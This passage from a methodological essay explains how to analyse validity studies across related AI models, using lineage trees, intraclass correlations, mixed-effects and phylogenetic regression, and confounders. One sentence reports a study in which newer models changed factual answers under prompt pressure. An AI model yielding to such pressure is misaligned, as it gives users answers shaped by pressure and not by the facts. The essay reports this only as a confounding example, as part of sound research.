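where P₁(a|g) is the share of attempts in which the first model continued prompt g with the characters a, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. S is 1 if two models choose every continuation equally often and 0 if they never choose the same one. For example, suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations. One model splits 75 to 25 between them and the other 25 to 75. The top of the fraction is 0.375 and the bottom is 0.625, so S is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51.

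Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. For five Mistral descendants whose ancestry is public, the tree built from maths prompts matched the true one exactly, while the tree built from code prompts had the right branches but the wrong root. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were mixed together even though they come from different developers. All three developers had trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. The method therefore seems to detect shared data as well as shared weights, which family names and model cards would not do.

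Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict six benchmark scores for model families they had left out when fitting the prediction. The predicted and true scores correlated at 0.68 on average. This is a concern for validity studies, because related models are likely to score alike on a criterion that depends on the same abilities.

PhyloLM has two limits. Chat services add hidden text to every prompt, so two chat models may be continuing different prompts without the researcher knowing, which is why Yax and colleagues drew separate trees for chat models. Neighbour joining also assumes that common ancestors are extinct, but a panel of language models may include both Mistral 7B and the models made from it. The tree puts them all at the tips of branches, so the distances between models are more reliable than the apparent lines of descent.

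*LLM DNA* (2025) later extended the idea to 305 models, building a tree from their behaviour, again with neighbour joining. It consistently grouped models from the same family together. Ogawa and colleagues try to work out which model is the parent and which is the child, which PhyloLM can't do because similarity is the same in both directions. Their method, TRACE-Edge, relies on fine-tuning raising the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and on later descendants keeping much of this increase. When it could use the actual training examples, it identified the correct parent for 74 per cent of models in 25 small trees that the researchers built. Guessing would get about 17 per cent right in a tree of seven models.

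TRACE-Edge needs the probability of each token and a list of the datasets that developers might have used for fine-tuning, which makes it hard to apply to an ordinary panel. It also can't handle models made by merging two parents. A validity study loses little without it, because a parent and its child duplicate each other's evidence whichever came first. Knowing which model is the parent is useful mainly for checking what a model card claims.

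### Related on one measure, unrelated on another

Models can be related in general and still differ on the measure in question, so a PhyloLM similarity of 0.6 doesn't mean that two models' cooperation rates correlate at 0.6. Malmqvist (2026) gives an example in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*. He added combinations of 100 randomly chosen adjectives to the prompts of 285 multiple-choice questions, estimated how much each adjective changed the accuracy of five models, and ranked the adjectives by the size of their effect on each model.

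The rankings for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.44. Correlations for other pairs were close to zero, such as 0.12 for Llama 3 70B and Microsoft's Phi-3 and −0.04 for DeepSeek R1 and o3. Malmqvist calls this a lineage effect. But only one of the ten pairs came from a single developer, so we can't tell from this result how much a shared developer usually matters.

"Academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and was the most harmful one for GPT-4o mini. Much the same words affect the two models, but in nearly opposite directions. A study that used the gain from the word "academic" as its predictor would have found no resemblance between them.

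General similarity is therefore useful for finding candidate groups and near-duplicates, but a researcher still has to check it against the measures in the study. For a tree from PhyloLM, this means checking whether models close on the tree also have similar cooperation and finishing rates. For families or developers, the intraclass correlation shows whether models in the same group have similar rates.

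### Estimating the intraclass correlation

The usual estimate compares two quantities. The *between-family mean square* is the variance of the family averages multiplied by the number of models per family. The *within-family mean square* is the average variance inside the families. If families didn't matter, the two would be about equal. With m models in each family, the estimate is

ICC = (between − within) / [between + (m − 1) × within]

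The six invented models from the first section belong to three families of two, which finish 77, 56 and 50 per cent of their projects on average. The variance of these averages is 201. Multiplying it by two, the number of models per family, gives a between-family mean square of 402. The variances within the families are 18, 72 and 50, which average 46.7. The intraclass correlation is (402 − 46.7) / (402 + 46.7), or 0.79.

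The interval around the estimated intraclass correlation comes from the ratio of the two mean squares, here 8.6. For three families of two, the cut-offs of the F distribution are 16.0 and 39.2. Dividing 8.6 by the first and multiplying it by the second gives 0.54 and 337. Converting each ratio F back with (F − 1) / (F + m − 1), where m = 2 is the number of models per family, gives −0.30 and 0.99. Negative values count as zero here, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.99, and three families barely narrow down the intraclass correlation.

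Twelve families give a better estimate of the intraclass correlation, but still an imprecise one. Kumar and colleagues publish each model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, so the correlation can be calculated for a real panel. Because the families are unequal in size, m becomes an adjusted average size, here 3.26. The between-family mean square is 810 and the within-family one is 194, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.49, with an approximate interval from 0.17 to 0.79. Scores differ between families, but they also vary a lot within them. The four Nemotron models solve between 37 and 94 per cent of the problems, and the smallest Qwen3 model solves 55 per cent while the other nine entries in its family solve 85 per cent or more.

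Kumar and colleagues' own analysis of the games shows the same uncertainty. They estimated how much model families differ in cooperation, measured from 0 to 1 by how close play comes to what would be best for the group. The standard deviation between families was 0.084, with an interval from 0.030 to 0.163. The variance at the top of that interval is about 30 times the variance at the bottom. They don't report the standard deviation within families, so the intraclass correlation of cooperation can't be calculated from these figures.

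With so few families, a non-significant test for family differences does not justify setting the intraclass correlation to zero. It is better to repeat the calculation with a low, a middle and a high value and report all three results.

### The effective number for the 41 models

The effective number of models depends on what the researcher is estimating. Hossain and colleagues measured how much evidence a panel of voting judges provides. Their formula is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 provide as much evidence as 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5, independent judges.

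For a validity correlation, two models repeat each other's evidence only to the extent that they are alike on both the predictor and the criterion, so the formula uses the product of the two intraclass correlations:

effective number = N / [1 + ICC₁ × ICC₂ × (Σn² / N − 1)]

N is the number of models and Σn² is the sum of the squared family sizes. The final bracket is the average number of relatives a model has in the panel. If either intraclass correlation is zero, the effective number is N. The formula is an approximation that works best when the true correlation is weak.

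Kumar and colleagues' 41 models fall into 12 families, with 4, 4, 1, 6, 2, 1, 4, 2, 2, 10, 3 and 2 models. The squares of these sizes add up to 211, so the average model is in a family of 211 / 41, or 5.15. That includes the model itself, so it has 4.15 relatives on average. If both intraclass correlations are 0.7, their product is 0.49, the denominator is 1 + 0.49 × 4.15 = 3.03, and the effective number of models is 41 / 3.03, or 13.5.

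Grouped by developer, 15 of the models are from Alibaba, 8 from Google, 6 from IBM, 4 from NVIDIA, 2 each from Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, and 1 each from OpenAI and Mistral. The average model now has 7.66 relatives. The table gives the effective number for both groupings, along with Fisher's interval around an observed correlation of 0.5. For 41 unrelated models, that interval was 0.23 to 0.70.

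| Grouping | Assumed ICC of both measures | Effective number of models | 95% interval around an observed 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 families | 0.5 | 20 | 0.08 to 0.77 |
| 12 families | 0.7 | 13.5 | −0.06 to 0.82 |
| 9 developers | 0.5 | 14 | −0.04 to 0.81 |
| 9 developers | 0.7 | 9 | −0.27 to 0.88 |

The intraclass correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 are assumptions chosen for illustration. A correlation of 0.5 across these 41 models is just significant if the intraclass correlation is 0.5 and well short of significance if it is 0.7.

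The table probably exaggerates the difference between the two groupings, because it uses the same intraclass correlation for both. Larger groups usually contain more varied models, which lowers the correlation. On MATH-500, it is 0.49 for families and 0.38 for developers, largely because Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models average 62 per cent while its Qwen3 and Qwen3.6 models average 89 and 93. If both the predictor and the criterion had the same intraclass correlations as MATH-500, the effective number would be about 20 with families and 19 with developers.

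The uncertainty in the intraclass correlation matters much more here than the choice of grouping. The MATH-500 interval for families runs from 0.17 to 0.79. The 41 models would be equivalent to about 36 unrelated ones at the low end and about 11 at the high end.

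## Analysing models that come in families

The effective number of models is a sample size reduced to account for related models. A researcher can also include the families in the analysis, which shows whether an association holds within families or only between them. The methods for doing this can disagree sharply, as they do in a constructed example with twelve models from three families.

| Family | Cooperation rates (%) | Average | Projects finished within budget (%) | Average |
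| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 20 | 31, 27, 33, 29 | 30 |
| E | 42, 44, 46, 48 | 45 | 51, 47, 53, 49 | 50 |
| F | 67, 69, 71, 73 | 70 | 71, 67, 73, 69 | 70 |

Across all 12 models the correlation is 0.985. An analysis that treats the models as unrelated puts the slope 18 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in 100 million. But within each family the correlation is exactly 0. The whole association comes from the three family averages, which happen to lie on a straight line. The intraclass correlations are 0.99 for cooperation and 0.98 for finishing, so by the formula in the previous section the 12 models provide about as much information as 3.1 unrelated ones.

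### One point per family

The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each family, or to average each family into one point. Linguists and biologists first used this approach because related languages and related species resemble each other, much as related AI models do. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) object in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* that it throws away most of the data and still doesn't produce independent points, since separate families may share ancestors that nobody has identified. AI families are also not independent when their developers train on the same web pages.

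In the example there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to pick one model per family, and all of them give a correlation of at least 0.98, but three points need a correlation of 0.997 to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. The three family averages have a correlation of exactly 1, which passes that test only because I chose round numbers. A permutation test doesn't depend on the points being so neat. Three points have six possible orders, and two of them are perfect, one rising and one falling, so the p-value is 0.33.

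Averaging each family's results is usually better than picking one model per family, because it uses every model and leaves the researcher no choice of which to keep. But a family of one then counts as much as a family of ten, although its average is less certain. Averaging would reduce the 41 models of Kumar and colleagues to 12 points, and a correlation across 12 points must reach 0.58 to be significant. Either method can only show whether families that cooperate more also finish more projects, not whether the more cooperative models within a family do.

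### Shuffling within families

Within-family permutation tests whether scores are associated within families. The researcher shuffles the criterion scores among the members of each family, never across families, and recomputes the correlation each time. Each shuffle preserves the differences between families, so only an association within families can make the real correlation stand out from the shuffled ones.

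The four models in each family can be ordered in 24 ways, so the three families together have 24³ = 13,824 arrangements. All of them give a correlation between 0.970 and 0.9996 across the 12 models. The observed correlation is 0.985, and 7,438 arrangements match or exceed it, for a one-sided p-value of 0.54. Shuffling all 12 models without regard to family would almost never produce a correlation that high.

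The test assumes that the members of a family are interchangeable if there is no association. This assumption fails when some members are more closely related than others. A family with only one model contributes nothing to the test, and a pair can be ordered in only two ways, so a panel made of pairs needs at least five pairs to get a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran both shuffles on 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. Their four predictors measured how similarly a model represents different languages internally. Their criterion was transfer, which they measured by fine-tuning each model on English examples and testing it on other languages in five tasks. Four families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3) had five sizes each, and SmolLM3 was the only model from its family.

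Two of the measures correlated strongly with transfer across all 21 models. ILO, which measures how often a word's nearest neighbours inside the model come from other languages, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. ANC, which measures whether single neurons respond alike to a sentence and its translation, had a correlation of 0.84. Both had a p-value of 0.0001 when the researchers shuffled transfer scores across all models. When they shuffled only within families, the p-value was 0.014 for ILO and 0.405 for ANC. They concluded that ANC's correlation comes from differences between families and recommended ILO.

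The evidence for ILO over ANC is weaker than those two p-values suggest. ANC correlated positively with transfer in three of the four larger families (0.90, 1.00 and 0.70) and negatively in XGLM (−0.70). ILO's correlations, in the same order, were 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.10. With five models per family, a few swapped ranks account for the differences, and Holmström and colleagues call the single-family figures uninformative. They also note that larger models in a family tend both to share more across languages and to transfer better. They adjusted for size in the correlation across all models but not in the within-family shuffle, so size could explain part of ILO's result.

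### Regression with a family term

A *mixed-effects regression* keeps every model and adds a random intercept for each family:

Y_ij = β₀ + β₁X_ij + u_j + e_ij

Y_ij is the share of projects that model i of family j finishes, and X_ij is its cooperation rate. The random intercept u_j raises or lowers Y for every model in family j, and its variance across families is τ². The model's own deviation is e_ij, with variance σ². The equation assumes that families are unrelated to each other, that their intercepts follow a normal distribution, and that a family's intercept is independent of how cooperative the family is.

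The single slope β₁ mixes two associations. In the example, the within-family slope is 0 and the between-family slope is 0.8, meaning that a family with one more point of cooperation finishes 0.8 points more projects. With four models per family, the regression weights them as follows:

- within-family slope: S_W / σ²
- between-family slope: S_B / (σ² + 4τ²)

S_W, the sum of squared distances of the models' cooperation rates from their family averages, is 60. S_B, the sum of squared distances of the family averages from the overall average, counted once per model, is 5,000. If τ² is small, the between-family slope gets most of the weight.

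Here the standard fitting method estimates τ² at zero because the family averages lie on a line, which leaves no variation for the random intercepts to explain. The slope becomes (60 × 0 + 5,000 × 0.8) / 5,060 = 0.79, which is 18 standard errors from zero (standard error 0.044). Ignoring the families gives the same result. A family random intercept in a paper's methods may therefore give no protection against this problem. If τ were 10 percentage points instead, the slope would be about 0.5, which is neither the slope between families (0.8) nor the slope within them (0).

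The economist Yair Mundlak proposed the usual repair in 1978, which is to give the two associations separate slopes:

Y_ij = β₀ + β_W(X_ij − X̄_j) + β_B X̄_j + u_j + e_ij

X̄_j is the family's average cooperation rate. β_W is the slope among members of one family, and β_B is the slope across families. In the example, β_W is 0 and β_B is 0.8.

The 95% interval for the within-family slope, β_W, runs from −0.82 to 0.82, so the data are only just compatible with a slope as steep as the one between families. Cooperation rates vary by only six points within a family, which is too little to estimate the slope precisely. For the same reason, the p-value of 0.54 from the within-family shuffle doesn't show that the association is absent.

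Some researchers give each family a fixed intercept instead of drawing the intercepts from a common distribution. This yields the same β_W but no estimate of β_B. It suits a panel with very few families because it doesn't require estimating τ². MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, point out that fixed intercepts remove only what affects all members equally. Their example is a classroom where some pupils benefit more from a good teacher than others. Similarly, a new post-training recipe might affect the large models in a family more than the small ones, and the large ones would then still resemble each other after the adjustment.

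*Random slopes* add a term v_j to β_W so that the within-family association can differ by family. In Holmström and colleagues' figures for ILO, the association was strong in three families and absent in XGLM, which suggests that such differences can matter. If slopes differ and the regression omits v_j, the interval for β_W is too narrow for a claim about families outside the panel. But random slopes need many families, each with several members that differ on the predictor. In the example, each family's slope has a standard error of about 0.6, so three families are too few to tell whether the slopes vary.

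### Standard errors when families are few

*Cluster-robust* standard errors change a regression's estimated uncertainty but not its coefficients. The method adds up the errors within each family before squaring them, so it allows errors to be correlated in any way within a family and assumes independence only between families. It has become routine in economics, where a study may have hundreds of schools or firms.

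The method works badly with few families because it estimates uncertainty from the variation among family totals. In the example, the usual version gives a standard error of 0.0049, about a ninth of the 0.044 from a regression that ignores families. This puts the slope about 160 standard errors from zero. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that these standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, sometimes much too small. They prefer a version that leaves out one cluster at a time, which simulations suggest is usually more reliable. In the example it gives 0.018, which is still far too small.

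The *wild cluster bootstrap*, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including in most analyses, works as follows:

1. Fit the regression with the slope forced to zero and keep the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted scores.
2. For each family, flip a coin. On tails, reverse the sign of every residual in that family.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted scores, refit the regression with a free slope, and divide the slope by its cluster-robust standard error.
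4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose result is at least as extreme as the real one.

Three families allow only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs. The observed pattern and its exact reverse are always equally extreme, so the p-value can't go below 2/8 = 0.25. In the example it is 0.5, because reversing the middle family's sign changes nothing. The minimum is 0.0625 with five families and 0.031 with six, so the test needs at least six families to reach the 5 per cent level. Some versions of the test draw from six multipliers instead of two signs, which gives finer p-values but adds no information.

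Models can also be clustered by family or by developer. Simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues cite found that clusters that are too narrow often produce false positives, while clusters that are too broad reduce power and, if there are few of them, can also produce some false positives. One common rule is to use whichever grouping gives the larger standard error. For the 41 models of Kumar and colleagues, this means calculating the standard error twice, once with the 12 families as clusters and once with the nine developers.

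The *Kenward-Roger* correction, an alternative for mixed-effects regressions, enlarges the standard error to allow for uncertainty about τ² and calculates how many independent comparisons the slope rests on. The slope of 0.79 in the example rests on about one, compared with ten in ordinary regression. The multiplier for a 95% interval therefore rises from 2.2 to about 12, and the interval widens from 0.69–0.89 to roughly 0.25–1.33. The slope is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, because the correction relies on the three averages lying exactly on a line.

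A Bayesian analysis replaces the estimate of τ with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values that the researcher sets before fitting the model. This prevents τ from collapsing to zero. The researcher can base the prior on other data, such as the competition-maths scores that Kumar and colleagues published, which imply a standard deviation between families of about 14 points. The table shows how different values of τ would affect the between-family slope in the example.

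| Standard deviation between families (τ) | Approximate 95% interval for the between-family slope |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 5 points | 0.51 to 1.09 |
| 10 points | 0.24 to 1.36 |
| 14 points | 0.03 to 1.57 |
| 20 points | −0.31 to 1.91 |

Three families are too few to determine which row is right. A Bayesian analysis of so few families depends mostly on its prior, so the researcher should report results under at least two priors.

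The last check is to refit the regression with each family left out in turn. This can reveal a result that depends on one unusual family, but not one that depends on having very few families. In the example, the slopes are similar: 0.775 without D, 0.794 without E and 0.775 without F. However, each refit uses only two families, and a line fits two averages perfectly.

### Regression with a relatedness matrix

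The methods described so far treat two models as either members of the same family or unrelated. Evolutionary biologists have a more flexible method, because they often know the family tree of the species they compare.

As Macklin-Cordes and Round explain, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1985 how to get independent observations from related species without discarding any. Two sister species share most of their history, so their traits are not independent. But any difference between them must have arisen after they split, and no other pair on the tree shares that period. Felsenstein therefore analysed differences instead of raw values, first between sisters, then between the averages of neighbouring branches, and so on down to the root. He divided each difference by the size he would expect from the time since the split, and ran ordinary statistics on the results.

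Alan Grafen turned this into a regression in 1989. The equation is the usual one,

Y_i = β₀ + β₁X_i + ε_i

but the errors ε have a covariance matrix σ²C, where each entry of C is the expected resemblance between two species. For a tree that splits in two at every branching, and a trait that drifts at random, Grafen's regression gives the same answer as Felsenstein's differences.

The matrix reduces the weight of near-duplicates. Suppose a researcher averages three models, two of which have errors that correlate at 0.8 while the third is unrelated. The regression gives the two correlated models 26 per cent of the weight each and the third 47 per cent. A family random intercept is a special case in which C has the same value for any two models in the same family and zero for pairs from different families.

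Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, explains why linguists find family intercepts insufficient. The intercepts treat Spanish and Portuguese as no more alike than Spanish and Greek, because all three are Indo-European. They also treat all families as equally close-knit, although the Mongolic languages split 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic ones more than 10,000 years ago.

Jäger compared three analyses of 1,182 languages to see whether languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct sounds. Treating the languages as independent gave a correlation of 0.39. With family intercepts, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them, the same pattern as in the three-family example. A model that also included a tree of the world's languages gave 0.58 and −0.04, and fitted the data far better. With over a thousand languages, the within-family interval (−0.10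 to 0.02) was narrow enough to rule out a sizeable association within families, which a sample of twelve AI models can't do.

A tree can also reveal an association that family intercepts miss. Jäger tested whether languages that use more prefixes also tend to put words such as "in" before the noun. Across 422 languages, the family-intercept model gave an interval of −0.67 to 0.98 for the within-family correlation. With the tree, the estimate was 0.35 (interval 0.07 to 0.62).

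Some members of an AI family are also more alike than others, and a family intercept can't account for that. When Yax and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from PhyloLM similarities, the predicted and true scores correlated at 0.64 on average even within single families, though some families had very few models.

A study of AI models could adapt Jäger's regression. In his model, the expected resemblance between two languages shrinks with the length t of the path between them on the tree, in proportion to e^(−kt), where k sets the rate. PhyloLM defines the distance between two models as −log S, where S is their similarity, so their expected resemblance would be S^k. Two models with a similarity of 0.6 would have an expected resemblance of 0.6 if k is 1 and 0.22 if k is 3. The regression estimates k from the scores, which answers the objection that general similarity may be a poor guide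 to cooperation. If cooperation rates don't depend on ancestry, k will be large and the models will be treated as unrelated. The researcher should also check that the matrix of expected resemblances is a valid covariance matrix. Distances along a tree guarantee this, but raw similarities may not.

Sample size is again the limit. Biologists have a similar parameter, Pagel's lambda, which scales how strongly a trait follows the evolutionary tree, and Macklin-Cordes and Round report that it is unreliable with fewer than 20 species. A panel of 15 models is too small to estimate k, so the researcher should fix k at several values and report the result for each.

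### Uncertain trees, distillation and merging

An imperfect family tree can still be useful for analysing AI models, even though nobody knows the true one. Macklin-Cordes and Round argue that every analysis assumes some tree. An analysis that ignores ancestry assumes that all the languages or species split from a common source at the same moment, with no closer relatives among them, and this is almost certainly a worse tree than an imperfect guess. They cite evaluations in which tree-based methods usually beat methods that ignored ancestry, even when the trees were incomplete or partly wrong. Jäger's tree improved the fit even though it recovers only 59 of 84 language families with at least four members as single groups and makes Greek the closest relative of the Germanic languages.

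This answer is weaker for behaviours that developers set late in training. If cooperation comes mostly from post-training, a tree built from how models continue maths text may group the wrong models together. The choice of tree can also change the result a lot. In the three-family example, suppose the first two models in each family are close siblings, as are the last two, and each pair shares two thirds of the variance that the family average leaves unexplained. Between siblings, a 2-point rise in cooperation goes with a 4-point fall in finishing. The regression now gives more weight to those comparisons, so the within-family slope changes from 0 to −0.89 (interval −1.90 to 0.12) even though the scores are the same.

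Researchers can deal with uncertainty about ancestry by running the analysis on many trees. Macklin-Cordes and Round used 100 plausible trees of one Australian language family and got nearly the same answer from all of them. For AI models, a researcher could use a tree based on published lineage, PhyloLM trees built from maths prompts and from code prompts, and a simple grouping by developer. If the conclusion holds for only one of these, it depends on a guess about ancestry.

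Distillation and merging raise a different problem because they can give a model two lines of descent, while a tree places each model on one branch. DeepSeek's small R1 models descend from two lines, as does a merged model. Borrowing between neighbouring languages creates the same problem, and Jäger's analysis leaves borrowing out. *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic methods, describes attempts to model these non-treelike links as a relatively new area of research. Yax and colleagues left merging for later work.

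A matrix can record relationships that don't fit a tree, such as when a model merges equal parts of two unrelated parents, P and Q. The merged model's row can hold 0.5 for each parent, while the entry for P and Q remains 0. Researchers can compute entries like these from output similarities without knowing the models' history. Another option is to add two random intercepts to the regression, one for the family that supplied the weights and one for the teacher model that supplied the training outputs. This needs several models per teacher, which few panels have.

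### Which association answers which question

A developer choosing among its own versions, or a customer deciding whether to upgrade within one line, needs the within-family association. In the example it is 0, with a wide interval, but the uncertainty matters little because cooperation rates differ by at most six points within a family. Even the steepest slope in the interval would change the finishing rate by about five points.

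A company comparing developers needs the between-family association. D and F differ by 50 points in cooperation, so with a slope of 0.8, a buyer choosing between them would predict a 40-point gap in projects finished. If families differ for other reasons by about 14 points, as in the maths scores, the interval for that prediction is about 2 to 78 points. The buyer would do better to measure the finishing rates of D and F directly, and a between-family slope is useful mainly for families whose criterion nobody has measured yet.

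Neither slope shows that training a model to cooperate more would make it finish more projects. The within-family slope is more relevant to that question because models in the same family share more of their history, but they still differ in size and release date, which the next section covers.

How much we can learn from a study about either association depends mostly on the number of families. The thresholds in the first column are rules of thumb, and the second column is calculated for family averages.

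| Families | Smallest significant correlation between family averages | Between families | Within families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 | 0.95 with four, 0.997 with three | Plot the averages and make no general claim | Fixed intercept for each family; within-family shuffle |
| 5–9 | 0.88 with five, 0.67 with nine | Split regression with Kenward-Roger or a prior; wild bootstrap from six families | Same regression; within-family shuffle |
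| 10–29 | 0.63 with ten, 0.37 with 29 | Split regression, checked with the wild bootstrap | Add random slopes, with a prior, if most families have three or more members |
| 30 or more | 0.36 with 30 | Split regression or cluster-robust errors | Random slopes; relatedness matrix if ancestry is known or measured |

A relatedness matrix can also help with fewer families if the panel has at least 20 models and the researcher tries several trees.

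The most common warning sign in the software's output is a family variance of exactly zero, which many programs report as a "singular fit". It rarely means that families don't matter. With three families of four models and separate slopes, the estimate will be zero about a third of the time even if families account for half of the variance that cooperation leaves unexplained. If they account for a fifth, it will be zero half the time. The researcher should refit with a prior on τ or with fixed intercepts, rather than drop the family term.

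Another sign is a regression that fails to converge, meaning that the software can't settle on an estimate. This usually happens because the regression has too many variances and correlations to estimate from the number of families. Random slopes alone add two quantities, the variance of the slopes and their correlation with the intercepts. Researchers can reasonably simplify the regression if they decide in advance the order in which they will drop terms, for example the correlation first and then the random slopes. It isn't reasonable to try different settings until one converges with a significant slope.

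The result may also depend on one family. When Holmström and colleagues dropped OPT, the only family not deliberately trained on several languages, the correlation with transfer fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for ILO and from 0.84 to 0.64 for ANC. In the panel of Kumar and colleagues, the ten Qwen3 entries supply nine of the 29 independent within-family comparisons, while two of the 12 families have a single member and so supply none. A within-family slope from that panel would largely reflect Qwen3, so a study should report it with and without that family.

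## Separating the measure from release date, developer and capability

A family term in a regression accounts for the resemblance between related models, but it doesn't explain why some families both cooperate more and finish more projects. Cooperation may help them finish, but they may also be newer, larger or more capable, or come from a developer that trains for both. A third factor that affects both the predictor and the criterion is a *confounder*, and a panel of AI models usually has several.

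### Which models cooperate

Affonso's 25 models made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, which fall into eight categories. In several categories the models behave alike. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.06 for coordination games and 0.11 for games that test strategic depth. The models' cooperation rates vary far more, and the human rate falls near the middle of their range. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

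Across generations, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. Affonso's OpenAI series starts with a Mini model and ends with the smaller GPT-5 Nano, so part of the fall he reports comes from size. Within the GPT-4.1 generation, the cooperation rate was 15.1 per cent for Nano and 38.5 per cent for Mini.

Neither trend holds among frontier models. OpenAI's rate fell from 53.7 (GPT-4.1) to 23.0 (GPT-5.3), then rose to 48.4 (GPT-5.4), and Google's fell from 56.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 35.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Affonso also overstates the change a customer would see after upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. He writes that the new model defects 33 times more often, but defections would less than double, from about 50 to 94 per cent of rounds.

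Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its budget model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But the frontier models faced only scripted opponents, and his figures on reciprocity suggest that this contributed to the gap. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku only 50 per cent. Opus cooperated after 92.8 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and 4.5 per cent of their defections, against 68.5 and 5.1 per cent for Haiku. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of moves, its cooperation rate in these rounds would have risen from 37 to 51 per cent, closing almost half of the gap to Opus's 68 per cent.

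That calculation probably overcorrects. Some scripted opponents play tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move, so a cooperative model gets more cooperation back. The model's own disposition therefore causes part of the difference in opponents' behaviour.

Capability may also affect how often a model cooperates in the last round, when the opponent can no longer punish a defection. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth and last. Working out that it is safe to defect in the last round takes some reasoning. Greater capability could therefore lower a model's cooperation rate while raising the share of projects it finishes, which would hide a benefit of cooperation rather than create a false one.

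### Does the developer matter most?

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. He writes that it explains more variance than size, reasoning capability or generation, and cites a supplementary table. The table gives each developer's average and range, but not how much variance any factor explains. Its averages also don't match his rates for individual models. It lists Anthropic at 55.2 per cent, while his rates for the six Anthropic models average 60.2 per cent.

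The shares can be calculated from the 25 rates. A grouping with many labels explains some variance by chance, so the table includes the share that randomly assigned labels would explain on average.

| Grouping | Share of variance explained | Expected from random labels | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven developers | 40% | 25% | 0.12 |
| Frontier or cheaper model | 36% | 4% | 0.002 |
| Six developers, without Anthropic | 11% | 28% | 0.89 |

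The split between frontier and cheaper models explains nearly as much variation as the seven developers do, with one comparison instead of six. Frontier models also cooperated more than cheaper models from the same developer, by 31 points at Anthropic, 19 at OpenAI and 16 at Google. Some of this gap comes from the difference in opponents, so the data can't show how much is due to size or capability. OpenAI's models differ by 52 points, most of the 70-point range across all developers.

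Without Anthropic, developer labels explain less than random labels would. Affonso found the same pattern in the text that models wrote while choosing their moves. On average, texts by models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as texts by models from the same developer. When he removed Anthropic, the ratio fell to 1.0, which means no clustering by developer. His data support the narrower claim that Anthropic's four frontier models cooperate unusually often. In a validity study with this panel, those four models would be at the top of the cooperation scale. If they also did well on the criterion for some other reason, they could produce a correlation on their own.

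### How a third factor produces a correlation

In the diagram below, each arrow means "affects".

- Capability: cooperation ← capability → projects finished
- Size: cooperation ← size → capability → projects finished
- Release date: cooperation ← training methods of the period ← release date → capability → projects finished
- Developer: cooperation ← post-training recipe ← developer → training on long tasks → projects finished
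- Cooperation itself: cooperation → budget-sharing → projects finished

Cooperation helps teams only in the last path. The other four would make cooperation and finishing rates correlate even if sharing a budget did not help teams. For example, if two measures each correlate at 0.7 with capability and are otherwise unconnected, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

Release date can make a disposition correlate with almost anything that improves over time. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested how well models recover facts from hospital data and how far they change their answers when a prompt pushes for negative ones. Newer models were more accurate but changed their answers more under that pressure. A test of yielding to pressure would therefore appear to predict any skill that improved over the same period.

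A study should adjust for confounders, which would otherwise bias its result, but not for anything that cooperation affects, because that removes part of the effect the study is looking for. Suppose cooperative models finish more projects only because they overspend less. If cooperation correlates with careful spending at 0.8, and careful spending correlates with finishing at 0.75, then cooperation correlates with finishing at 0.6. Adjusting for careful spending reduces that correlation to zero, even though cooperation causes the models to finish more projects.

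Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a large human study in which the persuasive advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after adjusting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. This suggests that larger models persuade better mostly because they complete the task more reliably, but a buyer would still find them more persuasive.

A researcher should also avoid adjusting for a variable that both cooperation and capability affect. On LMArena, users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. If they reward both cooperation and capability, then among models with equal ratings the less cooperative ones will tend to be more capable. Suppose cooperation and capability are unrelated but each correlates at 0.6 with the rating. Adjusting for the rating would create a correlation of −0.56 between them. For the same reason, a capability score used as a control shouldn't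 include benchmarks in which agents work together.

These rules matter most for causal claims, such as that training a model to cooperate would make it finish more projects. A buyer who only wants a forecast can use a correlation that comes entirely from confounding, as long as the confounding stays the same in the next generation of models.

### One factor behind most benchmarks

Capability is the hardest confounder to avoid because so many scores depend on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database (it gives their number as both 15 and 17). Benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, correlated at 0.79, and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.68. Epoch AI's overall capability index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it includes them.

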